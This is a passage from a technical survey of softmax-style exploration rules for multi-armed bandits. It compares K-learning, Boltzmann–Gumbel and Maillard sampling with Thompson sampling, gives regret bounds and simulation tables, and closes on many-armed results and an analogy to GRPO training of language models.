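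Thompson sampling needs neither Δ nor T. In 2012, Kaufmann, Korda and Munos proved that for yes/no rewards its regret matches the Lai–Robbins bound, including the constant, as T grows. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues report that the version with normal posteriors, analysed by Agrawal and Goyal, has regret of order log(TΔ²)/Δ for each inferior arm, and at most of order √(KT log K) whatever the gaps are. Russo and Van Roy's information-theoretic analysis bounds the Bayes regret by √(½ KT log K) for rewards between 0 and 1, which is about 830 for two arms and a million rounds.

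| Result | Growth of regret | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and Robbins | At least log T | Each fixed problem, for any rule that does well on all of them |
| Kaufmann, Korda and Munos | log T, with the best possible constant | Each fixed problem with yes/no rewards |
| Agrawal and Goyal | √(KT log K) | Every fixed problem, including the worst gaps |
| Russo and Van Roy | √(½ KT log K) | On average over problems drawn from the agent's prior |

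The results for fixed problems hold for whatever arms the agent faces. The Bayes bound is weaker in that it allows much larger losses on problems that the prior treats as rare and gives no guarantee if the prior is wrong. However, it is simple and extends to settings where playing one arm reveals something about others.

### The same formula with different updates

The 2017 results apply to softmax exploration based on each arm's average reward. Two other families of algorithms also choose arms with probability proportional to an exponential, but they avoid permanent lock-in because they update the numbers in the exponent differently.

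EXP3 is an algorithm for bandits in which an adversary may choose the rewards. In its common form, it keeps a running total of each arm's losses, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. After playing an arm, it divides the loss by the probability it had of playing that arm and adds the result to that arm's total. The other totals don't change. It is more likely to play arms with low totals.

Suppose the better arm fails on its first try, when both probabilities are 1/2. Its total rises by 1 ÷ 1/2 = 2. If the learning rate is small, both probabilities stay close to 1/2, and each play of the certain arm adds about 1/2 ÷ 1/2 = 1 to that arm's total, so two plays are enough to level the totals. Under ordinary softmax exploration, playing the certain arm never changes the comparison. EXP3's robustness comes with regret that grows as √T, even on easy problems where Thompson sampling's regret grows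 as log T.

Softmax policy gradient, also called the gradient bandit algorithm, keeps a preference θ for each arm and chooses arm a with probability π_a proportional to exp(θ_a). After playing arm a and receiving reward R, it makes these updates, where α is the learning rate:

- The preference of the arm it played changes by +α(1 − π_a)R.
- The preference of every other arm b changes by −απ_b R.

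When π_a is close to 1, both updates are tiny, so the algorithm slows down as it approaches certainty. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proved that an arm's probability can't fall faster than about 1/t, so the agent tries every arm infinitely often. In the two-armed problem with α = 1, even an agent that had played only the certain arm would have about a 0.1% chance of trying the other at round 1,000, compared with 0.003% for softmax exploration with η = 3 log t after one failure.

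Mei and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges to the best arm if the learning rate is small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the proof to any constant learning rate, as long as no two arms have the same mean.

As with the schedule from 2000, convergence doesn't guarantee low regret. In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues found that on two-armed problems with rewards between −1 and 1, the algorithm's regret is logarithmic when α is slightly below the gap Δ, but can grow as a power of T when α is above Δ. The proof again uses one arm with a certain reward, here always 0, and a better arm with an uncertain reward, here 1 or −1 with a mean of Δ. If the better arm gives −1 often enough early on, its probability of being chosen becomes so small that the agent is unlikely to try it again before the run ends.

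Baudry and colleagues then measured how often this kind of failure happens. They ran the algorithm 10,000 times for 20,000 rounds each, with two arms that gave random rewards of 1 or −1 and whose average rewards differed by 0.1. They counted the runs in which the algorithm lost more than choosing arms at random would on average.

| Learning rate α | Runs worse than random choice |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06% |
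| 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% |

The agent therefore needs a lower bound on the gap to guarantee logarithmic regret with a constant learning rate, much as it did for Theorem 2's schedule. Without one, it can set α = √(log T / T), which keeps regret on two-armed problems to order √(T log T).

More arms make tuning harder. Baudry and colleagues proved that α must shrink in proportion to 1/K, and conjectured that the threshold is near 2Δ/K. Lattimore (2026) proved in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* that regret grows no faster than (log T)² with a much smaller learning rate, of order Δ²/log T when the largest gap is 1.

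*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits in Diffusion* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) proves logarithmic regret for learning rates up to the conjectured threshold in a continuous-time version of the problem, but the bound includes a constant that grows exponentially with the number of arms. For ten arms with gaps between 0.1 and 1, noise of variance 1 and a learning rate at half the threshold, that constant is about 4 × 10¹⁴. The actual regret may be far smaller, but the theorem guarantees very little for a run of realistic length.

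## An informative action among distractors: softmax rules that carry uncertainty

Cooling alone can't make softmax exploration favour little-known arms, so several researchers have made its choices depend on each estimate's uncertainty as well as its value. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) presents a small problem where this uncertainty matters a great deal.

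### One informative action

The agent chooses among N actions with fixed rewards, in one of two equally likely worlds:

- Action 1 pays 1 in both worlds.
- Action 2 pays 2 in one world and −2 in the other.
- The other N − 2 actions pay 0.999 in both worlds.

The agent knows these rewards but not which world it is in. Trying action 2 once would reveal which world it is. The other N − 2 actions are distractors, because they are never the best choice and the agent learns nothing from them.

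If the run lasts more than a few rounds, the best plan is to try action 2 immediately. This has no regret in the good world. In the bad world the agent gets −2 instead of 1, a regret of 3, so the average regret is 1.5. Thompson sampling draws one of the two worlds each round and tries action 2 if it draws the good one. In the good world it plays action 1 once on average before trying action 2, for a regret of 1. In the bad world it eventually has the same regret of 3, so its average regret is 2. The number of distractors doesn't affect this, because no distractor is best in either world.

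O'Donoghue and colleagues compared these results with soft Q-learning, a form of softmax exploration for problems with many steps. It values the next state at τ log Σ exp(Q/τ), a smoothed version of the largest Q. With only one step, it is the same as softmax exploration. Its estimate for action 2 is 0, the average of 2 and −2, so with η = 1/τ it tries action 2 with probability

P(action 2) = 1 / (1 + e^η + (N − 2)e^(0.999η)).

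Even at infinite temperature, where η = 0, this probability is only 1/N, so the agent wastes N − 1 rounds on average before it learns anything. Lowering the temperature makes the wait longer. The table shows average regret up to and including the first try of action 2. The softmax rows follow from the formula, and the K-learning row gives O'Donoghue and colleagues' reported bound for a rule explained below.

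| Rule | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| K-learning | at most 2.2 | at most 2.2 | at most 2.2 |
| Softmax, infinite τ | 6 | 51 | 502 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 14 | 136 | 1,361 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 98,000 | 1.1 million | 10.9 million |

O'Donoghue and colleagues write that soft Q-learning's regret grows linearly with N at best and would typically grow exponentially. The formula shows that regret grows exponentially with η but only linearly with N at any fixed temperature.

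The example was aimed at "RL as inference", a framework from which researchers derive soft Q-learning. The framework treats exp(η × reward) as proportional to the probability that an action is optimal, so softmax probabilities look like a posterior. In this problem, action 2 has a 50% probability of being optimal, but with 100 actions and τ = 1 its softmax probability is 0.4%. According to the same paper, the framework's algorithms remain popular because they are easy to implement and work very well when exploration isn't the bottleneck.

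### K-learning

O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, proposed K-learning, which keeps the softmax formula but replaces each estimate with

Q̃_i = τ log E[exp(Q_i / τ)].

The expectation E is over the agent's posterior for the value Q_i. The exponential gives high possible values more weight than low ones, so Q̃_i is never below the posterior mean, and the difference grows with the uncertainty. For a Gaussian posterior with mean m and variance v,

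Q̃_i = m + v/(2τ).

In economic terms, Q̃_i is the guaranteed payment that a risk-seeking agent would consider as good as the uncertain value. O'Donoghue uses an exponential utility function because, apart from expected value, it is the only one for which these guaranteed payments add up across independent rewards. That lets the agent calculate values step by step in longer problems.

In the distractor problem, action 2's softmax weight is now (e^(2η) + e^(−2η))/2 instead of 1. For large η this is about e^(2η)/2, which outgrows the other actions' combined weight of about (N − 1)e^η. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the agent more likely to try action 2, the opposite of its effect in ordinary softmax exploration.

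There are two ways to set τ. The first is to choose the τ that minimises τ log Σ exp(Q̃_i/τ), which is an upper bound on the expected value of the best arm for any τ. This problem is convex and so easy to solve. With 50 actions in the distractor problem, that τ is about 0.14, and the agent tries action 2 in the first round with probability 91%. With 1,000 actions, the probability is 94%.

The other way is a fixed schedule. For K arms and noise σ, it sets

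τ = √(σ²K(1 + log t) / (4t log K)).

Ignoring the logarithm, τ falls as 1/√t, and an arm's posterior variance v falls roughly as 1/n after n tries. The bonus v/(2τ) is therefore roughly proportional to √t/n, so it grows while the agent leaves the arm untried. This prevents the permanent lock-in that fast cooling causes when softmax uses plain averages.

With either choice of τ, Bayes regret is at most 2σ√(KT log K (1 + log T)), provided the posteriors narrow at least as fast as Gaussian ones would. With two arms, a million rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is about 4,500. Russo and Van Roy's bound for Thompson sampling is 830 in the same case. Both are upper limits, and they differ only by a constant and a logarithmic factor.

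With the exact Beta posteriors for the delivery company's three routes and τ = 0.1, K-learning raises A's estimate from 0.600 to 0.601, B's from 0.500 to 0.501 and C's from 0.5 to about 0.70. It then plays A about 25% of the time, B 9% and C 65%. The Gaussian formula would raise C's estimate to 0.75 and its share to 76%, because it allows for success rates above 1.

K-learning thus favours the little-known arm C, which softmax fails to do, and plays it even more often than Thompson sampling, which plays it 35% of the time. But K-learning still sends 9% of vans down B, even though its temperature is well chosen, since 0.1 is almost exactly the τ that minimises the upper bound for these three arms. If C's record were also 500 in 1,000, the minimising τ would drop to about 0.025, and B and C would each get about 2% of vans, compared with a few in a million under Thompson sampling.

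The cause is that all arms still share one temperature. In *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling*, O'Donoghue and Lattimore (2021) optimise a separate temperature for each arm instead. They report that the regret bound is essentially the same but the change can make a large difference in practice.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also proved a direct link to Thompson sampling by bounding the Kullback–Leibler divergence of K-learning's probabilities from the true probabilities that each action is optimal. That divergence would be infinite if K-learning gave zero probability to an action that might be optimal, so K-learning must eventually try every such action.

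### Noise scaled to the number of tries

Softmax exploration is equivalent to adding random noise τZ_i to each arm's estimate μ̂_i and playing the arm with the largest result, where the Z_i are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. This form makes softmax's fault easier to see. To derive it, suppose each arm has an alarm that rings after an independent, exponentially distributed time with rate w_i = exp(μ̂_i/τ). Arm i's alarm rings first with probability w_i / Σ_j w_j, which is its softmax probability. Each ringing time equals X_i/w_i, where X_i is a standard exponential random variable, so its negative logarithm is μ̂_i/τ + Z_i, with Z_i = −log X_i. The first alarm to ring therefore belongs to the arm with the largest μ̂_i/τ + Z_i, which is also the arm with the largest μ̂_i + τZ_i.

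The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28τ, so at τ = 0.1 softmax exploration adds noise of 0.13 to every route's average. The uncertainty about the true rate is only 0.015 for A but 0.22 for C. Thompson sampling also picks the route with the largest noisy value, but the noise in each value matches the uncertainty about that route.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used this form for their repair, Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, which plays the arm with the largest value of

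μ̂_i + (C/√N_i) · Z_i,

where N_i is the number of tries and C is a constant, ideally equal to the noise σ in the rewards. For the three routes, with C = 1/2 and the usual Gumbel distribution, it plays A about 48% of the time, the little-tried route C about 52% and B less than once in 1,000 rounds. It largely cures both faults without knowing the gap or the length of the run.

Its regret on a fixed problem has order σ² log²(TΔ_i²/σ²)/Δ_i for each inferior arm. The logarithm is squared because Gumbel noise produces large values more often than Gaussian noise does. After N tries, an arm that is worse by Δ is still chosen with probability of about exp(−Δ√N/C). This probability falls to 1/T after about (C log T/Δ)² tries, which is about 4,800 when C = 1/2, Δ = 0.1 and T is a million rounds. With Gaussian noise, it would take only about 2σ² log T/Δ² tries, or 690.

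Regret is also below 200σ√(KT) log K, whatever the gaps are. For ten arms, rewards between 0 and 1, and a million rounds, this bound is about 728,000. No rule could lose more than a million, so the bound is useful mainly for its rate of growth. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues say that it improves on UCB's bound of √(KT log T). Ignoring constants, that is true only when log K is less than √(log T), which for a million rounds means about 41 arms or fewer.

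Their Theorem 4 shows that the rule's regret can actually include the log K factor. When C = 1 and √(K/T) log K is at most 1, the regret is at least ½√(KT) log K on some problem with rewards between 0 and 1. Thompson sampling with normal posteriors has regret of the smaller order √(KT log K).

One advantage is that the guarantee still holds if the user underestimates σ, although one term of the bound includes a factor of exp(σ²/(2C²)). This factor is about 7 when C is half of σ and about 270,000 when C is a fifth of σ. The paper also gives a version for rewards with occasional extreme values, which replaces the plain average with one that limits the influence of those values.

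### Maillard sampling

A rule from Odalric-Ambrym Maillard's doctoral thesis achieves the better rate and keeps a simple formula for the probabilities. Bian and Jun (2021), in *Maillard Sampling*, revived it and presented it as a correction to softmax exploration. After one try of each arm, it plays arm i with probability

P(i) ∝ exp(−N_i Δ̂_i² / (2σ²)),

where Δ̂_i is the difference between the highest average and arm i's average. Ordinary softmax exploration has −Δ̂_i/τ in the exponent. Maillard sampling squares the difference and gives each arm its own inverse temperature, proportional to its number of tries.

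The exponent measures the evidence against an arm being as good as the current leader. Qin, Jun and Zhang (2023), in *Kullback-Leibler Maillard Sampling for Multi-armed Bandits with Bounded Rewards*, adapted the rule to rewards between 0 and 1 by using exp(−N_i · kl(μ̂_i, μ̂_max)), where kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two success rates. For yes/no rewards, this weight is a likelihood ratio. Route C has one success and one failure. That record has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 if C's success rate equals A's average, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the rate that best fits C's record. C's weight is therefore 0.24/0.25 = 0.96, against 1 for A. Route B has 500 successes and 500 failures, so its weight is 0.96^500, or about one in 700 million. Weights have the same interpretation in *minimum empirical divergence*, an older and more general rule that includes Maillard sampling as its Gaussian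 case. *An Asymptotically Optimal Policy for Finite Support Models* (2009) describes an arm's weight as the likelihood that the arm is actually the best.

The table compares the next choice under each rule, with softmax exploration and K-learning at τ = 0.1.

| Rule | A (600 in 1,000) | B (500 in 1,000) | C (1 in 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax exploration | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| K-learning | 25% | 9% | 65% |
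| Boltzmann–Gumbel | 48% | under 0.1% | 52% |
| Kullback–Leibler Maillard | 51% | almost 0 | 49% |
| Thompson sampling | 65% | almost 0 | 35% |

Unlike Thompson sampling, Maillard sampling ignores uncertainty about the arm with the highest average. If C's record were 6 in 7, its average would be 0.26 above A's, and Maillard sampling would almost never play A, because A's lower average comes from 1,000 tries. Thompson sampling would still play A 11% of the time. Ignoring this uncertainty does little harm, because the agent keeps playing C, and C's average will soon fall if its early results were luck.

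Maillard's thesis gave a worst-case regret bound of order √K · T^(3/4), but Bian and Jun could not verify the proof. They proved that the rule's regret is at most of order σ√(KT log T) and, for Gaussian rewards, matches the Lai–Robbins limit as T grows, including the constant. They also gave a modified version with a bound of order √(KT log K). Qin and colleagues later showed that the original rule achieves this bound too.

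The Kullback–Leibler version matches the Lai–Robbins limit for yes/no rewards, and its worst-case bound is of order √(μ*(1 − μ*)KT log K) + K log T, where μ* is the best arm's mean reward. The first term is small when the best arm rarely gives a reward. If the best arm is an advertisement that 1% of viewers click, this term is a fifth of its size at a 50% click rate.

The latest extension covers more kinds of reward, including counts and waiting times. Qin, Jun and Zhang (2025), in *Achieving Adaptivity and Optimality for Multi-armed Bandits using Exponential Kullback-Leibler Maillard Sampling*, replace N_i in the exponent with N_i − 1. They prove four guarantees at once that no earlier algorithm had combined in this setting:

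- Regret matches the Lai–Robbins limit in long runs.
- Worst-case regret is within a factor of order √(log K) of the best possible.
- Regret on each fixed problem is of no higher order than UCB's standard bound.
- Regret is lower when the best arm's rewards vary less.

The original rule is best implemented from the formula in the body of Bian and Jun's paper. The simplified version they recommend to practitioners in the conclusion leaves out N_i, probably by mistake. Without N_i, the rule again doesn't depend on how much data each arm has.

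### What goes into the exponent

Ordinary softmax exploration fails because its exponent contains only averages. The exponential form itself can't be the fault, because any rule that gives every arm a positive probability, including Thompson sampling, is a softmax at τ = 1 with the logarithm of each arm's probability in the exponent. K-learning and Maillard sampling show that other quantities, nearly as easy to calculate as averages, are enough to give strong guarantees. Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration supports this diagnosis less directly because it changes the noise, and one of the paper's reviewers doubted that the resulting probabilities still resemble softmax.

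*B3O* (2026) provides further support from a different problem, finding the maximum of an unknown function. GP-UCB, a version of UCB for this problem, evaluates the point whose estimate plus bonus is highest. *B3O* applies softmax to these scores and proves that this adds only a negligible term to GP-UCB's regret, provided the inverse temperature grows roughly as √t log t. When softmax is applied to plain averages, an inverse temperature above 2 log t risks permanent lock-in. Much faster cooling is safe with GP-UCB's scores because a neglected point keeps its bonus while the bonuses of evaluated points shrink.

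### The case for using these rules

A reviewer of the paper by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues asked why anyone should use a repaired softmax when UCB and Thompson sampling already solve the problem. The reviewer also said that reinforcement learning researchers already knew why softmax exploration fails.

On ordinary bandits, this objection mostly holds. Bian and Jun tested their modified rule on problems with up to 100 arms, running 200 trials of 20,000 rounds on each. With Gaussian noise, its average regret was comparable to Thompson sampling's, but its regret often varied more between trials. With yes/no rewards, its most aggressive setting, which multiplies the leading arm's weight by 16, had the lowest average regret among the rules that don't require the run's length in advance. This boost affects only a lower-order term in the regret bound, whereas shrinking the posterior's variance,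 the usual way to make Thompson sampling more aggressive, removes its guarantee.

A stronger reason to use Maillard sampling is that its probabilities have an exact formula, which makes the logged data easier to reuse. Suppose a company wants to estimate from old logs how a different rule would have performed. The standard method multiplies each logged reward by the new rule's probability of that choice and divides by the old rule's probability. Thompson sampling chooses an arm without calculating the probability of choosing it, so the company would have to estimate that probability by repeating the draw many times. If an arm's true probability is one in 10,000, then 1,000 repeated draws will miss it about 90% of the time. The estimate will then be zero, and the calculation will divide by zero if the log contains a play of that arm.

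Qin and colleagues tested this with two arms that paid 80% and 90% of the time, using logs of 10,000 rounds to estimate the average reward of choosing at random. With 1,000 repeated draws per round, half of the 2,000 Thompson sampling logs gave invalid results. The rest had a mean squared error of 0.020, compared with 0.008 for all the Kullback–Leibler Maillard logs. Both rules rarely play the worse arm, so even the lower figure corresponds to a typical error of about 0.09, nearly the whole difference between the arms. *Minimum Empirical Divergence for Sub-Gaussian Linear Bandits* (2024) found the same problem with a version of Thompson sampling for arms that share features, where the estimated probability of some arms was again sometimes zero.

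Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration doesn't have this advantage. Its probabilities have no simple formula either, as another reviewer of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues objected.

K-learning also works in some problems where Thompson sampling fails. O'Donoghue and Lattimore describe a game in which the agent picks a column, an opponent picks a row, and the opponent pays the agent the amount in the table. The unknown amount r is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

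| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | r | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | −1 |

The agent should always play column 1 if r is 1, and play each column half the time if r is −1. Suppose r is 1 but the opponent always plays row 2, so the agent never observes r. Thompson sampling draws r = −1 in half of all rounds, and in half of those it plays column 2 and loses 1. Its regret therefore grows linearly, by about 250 every 1,000 rounds, while K-learning's regret grows more slowly than linearly in such games.

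The same paper tested a constrained bandit, in which the agent had to maximise one reward while keeping the averages of others above zero. Over eight runs, Thompson sampling never fully met the constraints, and its regret appeared to grow linearly. K-learning's regret grew more slowly, and its constraint violations shrank towards zero.

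## Hundreds of arms: when ignoring uncertainty costs little

In the failures of softmax exploration described so far, an agent that gave up on the best arm too early was left with a clearly worse one, because there were few good alternatives. Suppose instead that the delivery company has 400 routes, with on-time rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. About 20 of them are on time more than 95% of the time, and about four of those are on time more than 99% of the time. If the first delivery on the best route is late and the company never tries that route again, it can still find another that is nearly as good.

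*Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, proves that softmax exploration has low regret in problems like this one.

### The condition and the bound

The theorem covers yes/no rewards, with each arm's success rate μ drawn independently from the same distribution. That distribution must put enough arms near the top. For small ε,

c₀ε^β ≤ P(μ ≥ 1 − ε) ≤ C₀ε^β,

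where c₀ and C₀ are positive constants. If rates are uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that an arm is within ε of 1 is simply ε, so β = 1. A larger β means that fewer arms are close to the top. The main theorem is for β = 1.

For m arms and T rounds, it bounds Bayes regret by a quantity of order m + T/m, ignoring logarithms. The m comes from trying every arm once, since an average arm is much worse than the best. The T/m comes from settling on an arm that isn't quite the best. With m arms, the top few have rates about 1/m below 1, so settling on one of them loses roughly 1/m per round. The sum is smallest, at order √T, when m is about √T. An agent with more arms than that can pick √T of them at random and ignore the rest.

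*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) shows that no rule can do much better. Suppose there are far more than √T arms. If the agent tries only √T of them, the best it finds is typically about 1/√T below the top, so it loses about √T over the run. If it tries more, it loses a fixed amount on average for each new arm, and the total is again at least of order √T. Tracking uncertainty avoids neither loss, so Thompson sampling can gain little.

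The greedy rule, which tries every arm once and then always plays the arm with the highest average reward, already achieves this rate for yes/no rewards. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor and Louëdec, 2021) also proves near-optimal bounds for greedy on a random subset of arms, but notes that greedy's regret can be linear in the standard problem with few arms.

### Where the softmax mistakes land

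Greedy still switches between arms, because each failure lowers an arm's average and may leave another arm with the highest average. Bayati and colleagues call this "free exploration". Softmax exploration also gives some probability to arms with lower averages, so Overman and Bayati had to show that this adds little regret, which they argue in three steps.

1. Call an arm good if its success rate is at least 1 − δ. With uniform rates, about mδ arms are good.
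2. Each good arm has at least a 20% chance that its average stays above 1 − 2δ forever, starting from its first try.
3. If r arms have averages above 1 − 2δ, softmax exploration plays any single arm whose average is below 1 − 3δ with probability at most exp(−ηδ)/r.

With 400 arms and δ = 0.05, there are about 20 good arms, and the expected number whose averages stay above 0.9 throughout is at least four. If η = 200, arms with averages below 0.85 together get at most 400 × e⁻¹⁰/4, or about 0.5%, of plays. The rest go to arms with averages above 0.85, a few of which may be bad arms that had lucky starts, but a bad arm soon fails if the agent keeps playing it.

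The 20% figure depends on yes/no rewards and success rates near 1. An arm that succeeds 99% of the time fails so rarely that its average contains little noise. If the noise is Gaussian and as large for the best arms as for the others, Bayati and colleagues prove only a weaker bound for greedy, of order m + T/√m. At its smallest, this bound is of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000 over a million rounds instead of 1,000. If even the best advertisement gets clicks from only 2% of viewers, the problem does not meet the theorem's condition, however many advertisements there are.

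The version of softmax exploration in the theorem is also almost greedy. In the simulations below, the schedule is η = 2m log t / log T, which is about 94 log t for 400 arms and 5,000 rounds. That is far above 2 log t, the level beyond which a two-armed agent risks permanent lock-in. Once the agent has tried every arm, it plays an arm less than 0.4% as often as another whose average is 0.01 higher. I therefore read the result as showing that early lock-in does little harm when many arms are good. I don't think it shows the same for a lot of random exploration.

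### Simulations with 5 to 2,000 arms

Overman and Bayati drew every success rate uniformly between 0 and 1. They tested several numbers of arms between 5 and 400, with 300 trials of 5,000 rounds for each, and several between 20 and 2,000, with 60 trials of 50,000 rounds for each. Thompson sampling started from a flat prior, which matches how they drew the rates.

With 20 arms and 50,000 rounds, average regret was 1,056 for greedy, 604 for softmax exploration and 102 for Thompson sampling. The softmax schedule is gentler with so few arms, at about 3.7 log t, so softmax exploration can sometimes recover from a bad start that would trap greedy, though Thompson sampling recovers far more reliably.

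With 400 arms and 5,000 rounds, softmax exploration had a regret of 398, about 200 of which came from trying every arm once. Thompson sampling had a regret of 444. Softmax exploration did better here, but only by about 10%, whereas with 20 arms Thompson sampling's regret was about a sixth of softmax exploration's.

Thompson sampling falls behind because it keeps testing arms that might be the best, even after it has found one that is nearly as good. A simple remedy is to give it fewer arms. Bayati and colleagues tested this on 100 random problems, each with 1,000 arms, 20,000 rounds, yes/no rewards and uniformly distributed success rates. They ran each rule on all the arms and on a random subset of about 141, the square root of the number of rounds. The table gives each rule's average regret as a multiple of the greedy rule's regret on the subset.

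| Rule | All 1,000 arms | Random subset |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 3.22 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling | 3.61 | 1.14 |
| UCB | 17.47 | 6.74 |

Using the subset cuts regret by about two thirds for both greedy and Thompson sampling, while choosing between those two rules changes it by less than 15%. Across 18 settings with yes/no rewards, Thompson sampling on a subset had between 0.94 and 1.53 times the regret of greedy on a subset. The many-armed results are therefore better evidence for considering fewer arms than for ignoring uncertainty. UCB's poor results show that a rule can also give too much weight to uncertainty, since its bonuses make it keep trying arms that have done badly.

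### When good arms are rare

To test whether the number of good arms causes the result, Overman and Bayati drew success rates from the Beta(1, β) distribution, for which the chance of being within ε of 1 is ε^β. At β = 0.3, half of all arms have success rates above 0.9. That share falls to one in ten at β = 1 and one in 100,000 at β = 5, so at β = 5 even the best of 400 arms typically succeeds only about 70% of the time.

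As β rose from 0.3 to 5, greedy's regret over 5,000 rounds rose from 43 to 389 with 50 arms, and from 266 to 613 with 400 arms. More arms partly offset the scarcity of good ones. Softmax exploration's regret also rose with β. These results show that the problem gets harder for rules that ignore uncertainty. The experiment did not include Thompson sampling, so it doesn't show how much of the extra regret a rule could avoid by tracking uncertainty.

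### Starting from prior information

With hundreds of arms, trying each one once is expensive. The agent can avoid this if it has some idea in advance of which arms are good. Overman and Bayati tested a variant of softmax exploration that replaces each arm's average with its posterior mean,

(4ν + S) / (4 + N),

where ν is a prior guess at the success rate, S is the number of successes and N is the number of tries. The guess counts as much as four observations. An untried arm has a score of ν, so the agent can start choosing immediately.

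They tried this with guesses equal to the true success rates and with noisy guesses, made by adding random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Thompson sampling used the same priors. The table shows average regret over 50,000 rounds.

| Prior guesses | Arms | Softmax with prior | Thompson sampling | Softmax without prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2,000 | 77 | 908 | about 2,000 |
| Noisy | 20 | 588 | 123 | 721 |
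| Noisy | 2,000 | 174 | 1,166 | about 2,000 |

The 721 in the table and the 604 reported earlier come from the same rule on the same kind of problem, since ordinary softmax exploration ignores the prior. They differ by chance, which shows how imprecise an average over 60 runs can be.

The test with accurate guesses is unfair to Thompson sampling. The guesses are exactly right, but the prior gives each one the weight of only four observations, so Thompson sampling uses many rounds to check them. A rule that treats the guesses as correct has an advantage that would not be reliable in practice. The noisy test is more realistic. With 20 arms, errors in the guesses can lead softmax exploration to the wrong arm, and Thompson sampling does much better. With 2,000 arms, some of the arms with high guesses really are good, and a few tries are enough to rule out the others.

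Another way of using the prior did worse. Overman and Bayati multiplied each arm's ordinary softmax weight by exp(ην), which increasingly favours arms with high guesses as η rises during the run. With 20 arms and noisy guesses, regret rose to 1,448 because the factor kept favouring overrated arms even after they had failed.

An agent that knows nothing about individual arms can start every arm's score at 0.9 and count that as one observation. A first failure then lowers an arm's score to 0.45, so the agent moves on to an untried arm, while a first success raises it to 0.95, so the agent tends to stay. With 200 or more arms, this clearly beat ordinary softmax exploration over 5,000 rounds. Over 50,000 rounds, it did worse with intermediate numbers of arms and was clearly ahead only with 2,000.

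The journal version of *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* reports different simulations, with fixed temperatures and up to 1,000 arms, in which noisy priors did worse. Errors in the priors with a standard deviation of only 0.1 increased the regret of greedy and low-temperature softmax exploration, and Thompson sampling was more robust to them. The two sets of simulations use different rules and schedules, so it isn't clear how much error in the priors is too much.

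### An analogy with language models

Overman and Bayati were motivated by the training of language models on questions whose answers a program can check. In the usual method, described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and the reward is 1 if that answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise.

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the standard algorithm for this. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each one's reward with the others'. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so GRPO makes answers like the two correct ones more likely and answers like the other six less likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from a reference version of itself. GRPO doesn't track uncertainty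 about any type of answer, so by the standards of bandit theory it should explore poorly.

Overman and Bayati suggest why it may work anyway. In their analogy, each arm is a way of answering, and a base model that already produces some correct answers is like a bandit with many good arms. If the model answers a question correctly 5% of the time before training, a sample of 64 answers includes at least one correct answer 96% of the time, and GRPO can make answers like it more common. If the model is right only once in 10,000 attempts, 64 answers include a correct one about 0.6% of the time. Otherwise every reward is 0, and comparing the answers gives GRPO nothing to reinforce. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that rewards are especially sparse when a model has had no exposure to a subject or style of reasoning.

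The result applies to GRPO only by analogy, and the journal version calls it "far from a model of what happens in GRPO". The theorem assumes one fixed set of independent arms. A language model answers many different questions, builds each answer word by word and uses the same parameters for all of them, so making one answer more likely changes the probabilities of others. GRPO also adjusts the model by gradient steps instead of calculating an average reward for each way of answering.

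The analogy would fit best if this kind of training mostly made a model's existing correct answers more common. Overman and Bayati cite evidence on both sides, and their theorem doesn't settle the dispute. Some studies find that training raises the chance that a single answer is correct, but not the chance that at least one of many answers is. Others find that training can enable models to solve new problems, depending on the details of training and testing.

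### Earlier tests with tuned temperatures

Researchers had found that simple rules could do well long before there was a theorem to explain it. Vermorel and Mohri (2005), in *Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms and Empirical Evaluation*, found epsilon-greedy "often hard to beat". Kuleshov and Precup followed in 2014 with a larger comparison of six algorithms:

- epsilon-greedy;
- softmax exploration;
- pursuit, which gradually shifts probability towards the arm with the highest average;
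- reinforcement comparison, which raises an arm's preference when its reward is above the overall average;
- UCB1, the standard version of UCB;
- UCB1-Tuned, which also takes into account how much each arm's rewards vary.

Thompson sampling was not among them, so the results cannot show whether softmax exploration would have beaten it.

The experiments used problems with 2, 5, 10 or 50 arms and reward noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.1 or 1. Each of the twelve combinations had 1,000 random problems of 1,000 rounds. Softmax exploration had the lowest regret in nine combinations. In the other three, which had the noisiest rewards and 10 or fewer arms, it came second to UCB1-Tuned.

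For each combination, Kuleshov and Precup ran softmax exploration at the fixed temperature that gave the lowest regret on that same combination. Their results for 10 arms show how much this tuning matters.

| Temperature τ | Regret, noise 0.01 | Regret, noise 0.1 | Regret, noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 112.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 101.9 |
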